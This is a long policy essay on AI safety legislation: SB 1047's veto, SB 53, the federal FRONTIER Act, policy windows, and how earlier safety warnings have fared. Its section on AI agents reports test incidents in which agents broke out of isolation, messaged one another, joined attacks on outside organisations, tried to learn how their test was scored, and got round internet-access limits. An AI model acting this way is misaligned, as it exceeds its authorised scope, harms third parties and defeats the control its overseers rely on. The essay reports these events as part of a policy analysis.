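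In August, Wiener gave up much of this. The Los Angeles Times (2024) reported that he had dropped the perjury penalty, changed the legal standard, and removed the new agency, so developers would send their plans to the attorney general instead. According to the campaign's own *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, the bill also no longer listed full shutdown or deletion of a model among the orders a court could issue.

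### Who fought over it

OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed the bill, as did the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, several trade groups and the former House speaker Nancy Pelosi. Elon Musk and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton supported it, and Anthropic came to favour it after the changes. Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account relies on anonymous sources among the bill's supporters, reports that opponents published a poll with a hostile description of the bill. It also reports that when people from both sides agreed on neutral wording, Californians favoured the bill by 62% to 25%.

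Some of the opposition relied on false claims. Brookings identified four, about how certain of safety a developer had to be, what perjury meant, how far the "kill switch" reached, and which developers the bill covered. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) recalled that some venture firms had spread a rumour that the bill would send start-up founders to jail. Wiener changed the bill partly because of such claims. But the bill did contain a perjury clause, which opponents distorted and which Kohler and Klaus thought had never been necessary. Better drafting might have avoided that part of the damage to credibility.

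Advocates' business ties also damaged their credibility. Dan Hendrycks, whose Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, was involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells AI testing. Leicht thought this lost the bill a lot of support before the conflict was resolved, and Astral Codex Ten says Hendrycks gave away about $20 million of equity. Leicht expected similar attacks on advocates, because the same donors often fund both groups that test models and groups that lobby to make testing compulsory.

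According to LegiScan's *Votes*, the state Senate passed an early version of the bill 32 to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the final version 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it 30 to 9 the next day. Senate opposition therefore grew by eight votes while the bill was getting weaker, though some of the seven senators who hadn't voted in May may already have had doubts. Still, the numbers fit Leicht's observation that the bill's critics kept opposing it despite real concessions.

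All four of the bill's named authors were Democrats, so it failed Green-Lowe's own test of sponsors from both parties.

### Newsom's reasons

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public "a false sense of security" if smaller, specialised models proved just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a system was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data, so that, as he read it, a large model doing a simple task would face strict standards. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

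Newsom agreed that the danger was real but rejected the bill's design, and nothing in his message suggests that he thought safety advocates had raised a false alarm. Some members of Congress who opposed the bill, however, had doubted the danger.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 may not have been decisive. A year later he signed a law with the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP, so he can hardly have found the threshold unacceptable. Astral Codex Ten pointed to Ron Conway, a wealthy investor who had helped Newsom fight off a recall campaign in 2021 and who lobbied against the bill. That explanation comes from the bill's supporters, and nobody has shown that Conway changed the outcome.

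### What followed the defeat

On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to advise him on AI rules. The group reported in June 2025 and recommended, among other things, that developers disclose more. Wiener built much of that advice into SB 53, the lighter law that requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53* (2025) treats SB 1047 as its predecessor. Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto.

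The Senate had passed an early, narrower version of SB 53 by 37 to 0. Its last vote on the final text was 29 to 8, almost the same as the 30 to 9 for SB 1047. So neither SB 1047's defeat nor SB 53's lighter text seems to have changed many votes in the legislature. But the governor vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53.

Soon after the veto, Leicht predicted four kinds of damage, and his predictions have had mixed results. He expected governments that disliked safety rules to use California as an excuse. New York and Illinois passed their own laws anyway, although governments elsewhere may have used that excuse. He thought other countries would doubt that California would ever help enforce rules against its own companies. The state now has its own safety law to enforce, which should ease that doubt somewhat. He expected Newsom's criticism to make compute thresholds easy to attack, but legislators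 have kept copying the 10^26 figure.

His prediction about organised opposition has held up best. Leading the Future, the industry's election group, formed less than a year after the veto with backing from Marc Andreessen, whose firm had fought SB 1047. In October 2025, according to Zeff, White House AI adviser David Sacks and OpenAI executive Jason Kwon suggested that some safety groups were serving themselves or hidden billionaires. Safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate them. But Green-Lowe could reply that a group like Leading the Future would have formed anyway, because the industry was growing quickly and states were considering many other AI bills.

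The defeat of SB 1047 probably both helped California pass a disclosure law and made anything stricter harder to pass. When Newsom vetoed the bill, he publicly committed to finding a better approach, and a law about published plans looked moderate after SB 1047. Dean Ball, who had opposed the bill, advised its supporters to split it into smaller pieces, such as audits, transparency and whistleblower protection. Legislators have more or less done so. SB 53 covers transparency and whistleblower protection, and in September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which outline a framework for independent audits.

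California has not brought back the duty of reasonable care or the shutdown requirement. In New York, Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on condition that legislators bring it closer to the law Governor Gavin Newsom was willing to sign in California, so they dropped its ban on dangerous releases.

In the two-period model, a defeat matters because it affects the chance of passing the rule later. In the earlier case, legislators always fix bad rules, and advocates have a one-in-four chance of winning now or an even chance later if they wait. Trying now is still better if a defeat leaves more than a one-in-three chance of passing the rule in the second period. California's chance after the veto was probably well above one in three for a disclosure law, but may have been below it for a duty of reasonable care.

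Nobody can know what would have happened without SB 1047, or how it would have worked as law. Without the bill, Newsom might never have appointed his experts, or legislators might have passed something like SB 53 sooner, before the industry had organised. Had it become law, an auditor might have noticed how poorly some developers isolated their test systems, or might have checked the paperwork and missed it. The bill's sponsors said in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024) that it had brought AI safety to the forefront of a national movement, but they would probably have said so regardless.

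### The warnings about biology

Leicht's complaint about false alarms depends on whether the alarms were false. AI developers have raised some that looked false afterwards. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared people would use it to produce fake news and spam. It released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

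The warnings about biological weapons are the most important test, because advocates relied on them heavily in 2023 and 2024. The best direct evidence is a randomised trial published in 2026, in which 153 novices attempted a set of laboratory tasks, some with access to AI models. Of those with access, 5.2% completed the core task, compared with 6.6% of those without.

Those percentages correspond to about four people out of 77 and five out of 76, so the trial provides little information about the size of any effect. By a standard calculation, the results are compatible with AI help cutting a novice's chance of success to about a fifth of what it would be without help, or raising it almost threefold. The trial does rule out a very large benefit from the models the novices used, which dated from mid-2025. If the unaided success rate was really 6.6%, a tenfold benefit would have meant that about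 two-thirds of the AI group succeeded. The trial cannot show how much current models would help, or how much any model would help someone with training and money.

Developers make stronger claims about the models of 2026. In the system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for help with novel chemical or biological weapons. The claim concerns skilled groups, whereas the trial tested novices, so both may be right. However, Anthropic was assessing its own product, and as Leicht noted, a report that a model has frightening abilities can also be good publicity for its developer.

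Nobody has publicly linked a biological attack to AI help. Advocates who told officials in 2023 that novices could soon use chatbots to make weapons seem to have been early but may still turn out to be right. During the debate on SB 1047, Anthropic said that serious misuse might be possible in one to three years, a period that ends around the summer of 2027.

### The warnings about AI agents

In December 2024 Leicht listed three dangers that advocates were trying to regulate before they existed. Besides biological weapons, he named models that could assist large cyberattacks and AI agents that could deceive or escape their users. He thought there was strong evidence that the risks were real, and doubted only that it was time to legislate. Less than two years later, the dangers from cyberattacks and agents had begun to appear.

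In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought the agents were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed at the end of July that its models had broken into three outside organisations during tests its staff had misconfigured. Reuters reported a fourth case in September.

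Later in September an OpenAI agent got round the limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI stopped that run and paused much of its other work on its most capable models. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

These events support the people who warned that AI agents would pursue a goal in ways their developers neither intended nor noticed. In the example of the senator and the adviser, the senator's trust should rise from 50% to about 91% after an event to which the adviser gave a 10% chance and an alarmist only 1%. The support is limited because the break-ins happened during tests of hacking ability, when the agents were already trying to attack something, and the known damage was small. The incidents also provide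 little evidence about whether a particular law would have prevented them.

The table sets the main warnings against the record up to December 2026.

| Warning | What has happened | Result so far |
|---|---|---|
| AI will help with large cyberattacks | Hackers use AI in real attacks, and OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", its highest level of cyber risk | Largely right |
| AI agents will deceive or escape their users | Agents broke into outside organisations during tests | Right on a small scale |
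| AI will help novices make biological weapons | No benefit found in a small trial with 2025 models | Early, still open |
| Superintelligence will arrive in 2027 or 2028 | The dates haven't come yet | Too soon to score |
| AI will cause human extinction | It hasn't happened | One chance to be wrong |

The scoring is generous in that different people made these warnings, few attached a date or a probability, and anyone looking back can pick out the ones that came true. A legislator who remembers only the biology warnings will reach a different conclusion from one who first heard about AI safety in July 2026.

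### What legislators think of AI safety groups

Nobody seems to have published a poll or interviews asking legislators how far they trust AI safety groups, so we have no direct measure of K. The indirect evidence is mixed. By one advocate's count, 40 sitting members of Congress have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence, up from a handful in early 2023. But members can discuss a danger without trusting the people who told them about it, and some may have learned of it from AI companies.

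Leicht's fears about party labels have not fully come true. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders had endorsed a declaration calling for humans to stay in charge of AI and for companies to be accountable. It also reported research by the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, in which the public ranked existential risk lowest among its worries about AI, below job losses and the effect on human relationships. The alliance may therefore have formed around other worries, and a politician who joined it over jobs might have little interest in a law about safety tests.

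Green-Lowe said the Republican staff he met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risks and were mostly waiting to learn the Trump administration's position. He was describing his own group's meetings, and congressional staff are usually polite to visitors.

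## How often the chance to legislate comes

Legislators may trust an adviser for years without getting a chance to act on the advice. In the two-period model, w is the probability that a rule can still pass if its supporters wait. People who want to lobby now usually think w is low, because Congress rarely regulates a powerful industry.

### Kingdon's three streams

The political scientist John Kingdon gave the best-known account of these chances in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). He interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in the late 1970s to learn why Washington suddenly takes up a subject it has ignored for years. He concluded that problems, proposals and politics develop more or less separately. Officials come to see some condition as a problem, often because of a disaster or an alarming statistic. Specialists work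 out proposals and argue about them for years. Elections and swings in the public mood change the politics. A policy window opens when a new problem or a political change makes action possible, and a law becomes likely only if someone brings all three together before the window closes.

Windows close quickly. Officials may decide that they have dealt with the problem, or they may try, fail and not want to try again. The event that caused the alarm may drop out of the news, or an important supporter may leave office. Sometimes nobody has a workable proposal, and writing one takes longer than the window lasts. Kingdon therefore thought the years of speeches, papers and failed bills mattered, because they made an idea familiar before a window opened. He also noticed that advocates often start with a solution and wait for a problem to attach it to, so a crisis can help pass a measure that has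 little to do with it.

Kingdon's theory explains policy windows better than it predicts them, and its three streams are less separate than he suggested. For example, a disaster can prompt people to write proposals as well as notice a problem.

### A law that was mostly ready

On 26 October 2001, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September, President George W. Bush signed the USA PATRIOT Act. The House had passed it by 357 to 66 and the Senate by 98 to 1. Much of it had been proposed before the attacks. The Justice Department had asked for several of its surveillance powers in the 1990s, and Congress had turned some of them down after the Oklahoma City bombing. Some of the Act's money laundering rules came from a bill that had stalled in 2000.

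Parts of the Patriot Act were useful. It made it easier for intelligence officers and criminal investigators to share information, and the commission that later studied the September 11 attacks blamed poor sharing for some of the missed chances to stop them. But Section 215, which let the FBI demand business records for terrorism investigations, was used in a way most members of Congress had not expected. From 2006 a secret court allowed the National Security Agency to use it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. The public learned of this in 2013, and in 2014 the federal Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

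Members who distrusted the bill had won one concession, which was that 16 of the surveillance provisions would expire at the end of 2005 unless Congress renewed them. Congress later made 14 of them permanent but gave Section 215 and one other provision new expiry dates. One of those dates forced the 2015 vote that ended the bulk collection.

A law passed in a panic will consist largely of text that people have already written, so AI safety groups have a strong reason to keep a draft ready. But companies and government agencies can prepare drafts too, and legislators in a hurry have little time to find the faults in any of them.

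### How long a law takes

Even a bill that passes quickly takes a long time to provide protection. Green-Lowe's October 2027 estimate for a well-supported bill allowed six to nine months for Congress to pass it and at least 20 more for the agency and the companies to prepare.

The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), has a shorter schedule. From enactment, the government would have 180 days to write its main rules, and large developers would have a year to publish a safety plan and hire an auditor. If Congress took nine months to pass the bill, as in Green-Lowe's estimate, the main duties would begin 21 months after introduction, compared with his 29. The table applies that schedule to two later starts.

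| Start | Main duties begin |
|---|---|
| Bill with massive support, May 2025 (Green-Lowe) | October 2027 |
| Three years of building support from May 2025 (Green-Lowe) | 2030 |
| FRONTIER Act, introduced again in January 2027 | October 2028 |
| The same bill, introduced after the 2028 elections | October 2030 |

These dates are optimistic. Agencies often miss their deadlines, and this one would have to begin by hiring experts whom AI companies also want.

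Whether October 2028 is soon enough depends on which forecast is right. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) set a target of an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though a company's target for its own product is likely to be optimistic. In July 2026, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected "weakly general" AI in August 2028 and the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported much later dates for artificial general intelligence. The median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record of prediction, expected it in 2047. Both dates assume that it arrives before 2100 and use a demanding definition.

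If OpenAI meets its target, only the bill in the first row of the table would have taken effect in time, and nobody introduced such a bill in 2025. If the Metaculus dates are right, a law that passes in 2027 would take effect four years before general AI, and one that waits for the next Congress would take effect two years before. If the institute's dates are right, there would be time to try again even after several missed windows. Even people who accept the slow forecasts have reasons to want some rules soon, since AI agents had already broken into other organisations' systems by the summer of 2026.

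### The first window and the fight over state laws

ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made AI a problem for Congress to address and created a political mood that favoured legislation. By the autumn of 2023 the head of OpenAI had asked for a licensing agency, and a Democratic and a Republican senator had outlined one. But Congress had no finished proposal. Muehlhauser's twelve policy goals were still outlines, and the Center for AI Policy didn't publish its model bill until 2024. Chuck Schumer, who led the Senate's Democratic majority, held nine closed forums on AI and published a roadmap with three colleagues in May 2024. It called for $32 billion a year for AI innovation and left the details of any safety rules to committees.

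The chance to legislate had passed by the end of 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, in September, and in November voters elected Donald Trump, who had promised to revoke Biden's executive order on AI.

Opponents of regulation then had their own opportunity. In May 2025 the House passed by a single vote a budget bill that included a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, as Broadband Breakfast reports.

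The margin exaggerates the support for AI safety. Ted Cruz, the freeze's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was sure to fail. Child safety groups, labour unions, musicians and state officials all had laws to protect. Leicht, in *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, thought it was easy to unite such groups against a freeze and would be much harder to get them to support a particular safety rule. The vote showed that many senators would not give up state laws without getting something in return.

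The White House then tried to bypass Congress. An executive order of 11 December 2025 told the attorney general to form a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband fund. In March 2026 the administration asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that a law like Colorado's 2024 AI Act is preempted where it conflicts with federal regulation. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission had no such power. EPIC's director had already said the same of the president.

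The pressure had some effect. In February a White House office wrote to the Republican leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the state's AI safety bill, which then died in the Senate. But the bill's author, Doug Fiefia, beat a sitting state senator in the June primary. According to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), he plans to bring the bill back in the coming session.

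State legislatures also offer far more chances than Congress does. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants a national standard, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about one in nine. Most of these have nothing to do with catastrophic risk, and the group counted them to show how confusing state laws had become. Still, an advocate who failed in California in 2024 could try again there in 2025, and advocates in New York and Illinois also had chances while Congress was doing very little.

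### The draft of June 2026

The second federal attempt began on 4 June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) lists four other House members who joined them, two from each party. Their Great American Artificial Intelligence Act covered research money, workforce programmes and cybersecurity, as well as safety rules for the largest models. It would also have barred state laws on the development of AI for three years.

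*Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. But many groups that wanted regulation attacked the draft. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the floor set by state laws into a federal ceiling. According to Roll Call, his group had begun an advertising campaign in Trahan's home state that week. The House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy wrote in a *STATEMENT* (2026) that the draft "does not meet the enormity of the moment". Twelve days after the draft's release, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze.

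The sponsors spent seven weeks revising the draft and split it into 11 bills. On 23 July they introduced the safety rules for the largest developers as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. Three days earlier, OpenAI had found that its own agents had probably attacked Hugging Face. The sponsors had written most of the bill before anyone knew of the attack, much as Kingdon would have expected. "The window to get AI policy right is closing," said Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, in a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office.

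### What the FRONTIER Act would do

The bill covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office sets out three levels of duty, and a company at one level also has the duties of the levels below it. The sums of money cover the previous three years.

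| Level | Which developers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone above the compute threshold | Publish a report on each new model, and report serious safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
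| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent | Submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

A new under secretary in the Commerce Department would write the rules, receive the reports and license the verification organisations. Developers could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day, and state attorneys general who signed up could help enforce the rules.

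The yearly audit and the continuing assessment require very different knowledge. An auditor checks whether a company followed its plan, while a verification organisation has to judge whether the company has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, which the bill defines as one where the model's expected benefits outweigh its risk. Suppose one assessor thinks a model has a 1-in-10,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills a million people, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 1,000. Their expected death tolls would be 100 and 1,000, and no test available now could show which assessor was right. The under secretary would also have to find an organisation's methods adequate before licensing it. Applying the bill would therefore require much of the knowledge needed to license models, although an unfavourable assessment would not in itself block a release.

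If a verification organisation concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use for 45 days on a preliminary finding or 90 days on a final one, and could renew the final order only after making a new finding. The company could ask for a quick hearing, where the government would have to justify the order. This power to suspend models would not amount to a licensing requirement.

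The under secretary would have to reconsider the compute threshold at least every two years, taking account of better algorithms and hardware. Under the July text, the under secretary could raise the threshold but only Congress could lower it, even though better algorithms are often a reason to lower it.

The preemption clause was narrower than the one in the June draft. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, their rules for companies and people who use AI, and their protections for children. Trahan's office gave California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the clause's targets. All three already existed, so a court might have had to decide whether their duties counted as new. The office's summary gave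 no end date for the clause, whereas the broader freeze in the June draft would have lapsed after three years unless Congress renewed it.

### How safety groups divided

Several groups that had doubted the June draft liked the July bill better. In *What They're Saying*, Rep. Lori Trahan's office quoted Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI calling it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he also saw flaws in it and thought it would be hard to pass. Encode AI, which had co-sponsored SB 1047 under an earlier name, called the bill a step in the right direction but said that important issues remained. AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. If the bill displaced state laws on the day the president signed it, a state could lose its incident reports a year before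 federal audits began.

Trahan's office chose these statements, so they are a poor measure of how the field divided. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, still had objections, as the title of its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) shows.

Leicht had argued before the midterms that safety advocates should be willing to trade state laws for federal ones. He expected politicians to concentrate on jobs and children as more people noticed AI, and he saw no obvious way for catastrophic risk to gain as much attention. Safety groups would become minor members of a large coalition, and their clauses would be the first ones cut when a bill needed one more vote. The industry's election spending would make this worse, because it could scare legislators away from safety groups more easily than from parents or unions. Accelerationists, who oppose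 most limits on AI development, would lose influence too, so he thought both sides should settle while they still dominated the debate.

Leicht proposed a narrow but strong federal safety law in return for somewhat broader preemption. He thought writing SB 53 into federal law would give the safety side too little, and suggested light testing before release or a modest form of company-based regulation. The two sides would have to negotiate privately, because safety groups seen bargaining with the industry would lose allies if the talks failed. Leicht expected the politics to be harder after the midterms, though some safety advocates thought the elections might produce a better Congress.

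The disagreement was largely about how much state laws are worth. Giving up the power to pass more of them matters little if they barely reduce the risk. But if a state is likely to act first after the next incident, a ban on new duties could do a lot of harm, and Congress might take years to lift it. Leicht called the July bill "actually worth going for". Safety groups would have given up much less under it than under his bargain, because it preempted state laws only in the areas it regulated.

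### The election of November 2026

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. According to Lau and colleagues, the party will have at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had been a major factor in their choice. That result combines worries about electricity bills and dangerous models, so it supports Leicht's point that safety isn't what most voters have in mind.

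On 19 November Trahan published a summary of a new version of the bill with what her office called "floor preemption". The bill would override state laws that protect people less than it does and leave stronger ones in place. For example, if federal law required companies to report an incident within a week, New York's 72-hour deadline would survive and California's 15-day deadline would not. The comparison would be harder if a state required quicker reports but exempted more companies, because someone would have to decide whether its law was more protective overall.

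The new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new ones with little human involvement. State laws cover a company's internal use of its models much more generally.

Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by 1 December, and Politico reported that Trahan might go ahead without him. According to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026), Obernolte had hoped in September for a hearing in November and a House vote in December. The House Science Committee had approved most of the companion bills in July, but the FRONTIER Act was still with the Energy and Commerce Committee. Trahan had not released the full text of her version by the end of November. Any bill that hasn't become law lapses when the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

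Frank Pallone, a New Jersey Democrat, is in line to chair Energy and Commerce, according to Keith's *Energy and Commerce Committee Faces New Direction After Midterm Elections* (2026). Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders oppose one because it would take work away from them. The joint committee that Marsh recommended would have to overcome the same resistance.

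Winning the House will be easier than winning the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to end debate. With 56 senators, Democrats would need at least four Republicans. The president could then veto the bill, and overriding him would take 67 senators and 290 representatives. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of strict requirements on companies.

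The new version also gives the industry less reason to help. Matt Schruers, the head of CCIA, wants one harmonised national approach, and a federal floor would let each state keep adding its own duties. Safety groups previously had a preemption clause to offer in return for Republican votes. Without it, they will probably need public pressure, perhaps from another serious incident, to win those votes.

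### Two readings of the reopened window

Less than two years after the first window closed, a bipartisan group in the House introduced a broader safety bill than the one Newsom vetoed. This is evidence against the fear that AI safety had only one chance. People who argued for waiting can add that the delay improved the bill in some ways. The new bill counts computing done after the first training run, which matters much more now than it did in 2023, and it sorts companies partly by how much they spend. Ball and Ramakrishnan had proposed a spending test for regulating companies instead of models in 2025, so research done between the two windows may well have improved the bill.

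But others had spent those two years passing laws. The bill's threshold, definition of a catastrophe, published safety plans and incident reports closely match those in SB 53, and its yearly audits resemble those in Illinois. If every advocate had waited until 2026, Congress might still have borrowed from think tanks or the EU, but it would have had no American law to copy.

The state laws also helped create the chance to legislate. Without them, the industry would have had little use for the national standard that Obernolte and Trahan offered. The California and New York laws therefore gave safety groups bargaining power as well as a model to copy. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the July attack and public opinion, which might have brought a bill forward anyway.

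Two windows are too few to estimate w, especially as neither has yet produced a federal safety law. The chance of a second attempt also seems to depend on which rule is proposed. Disclosure rules were soon proposed again, with audits and a power to halt dangerous models added. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing developers in 2023, but the FRONTIER Act would license only the organisations that assess developers.
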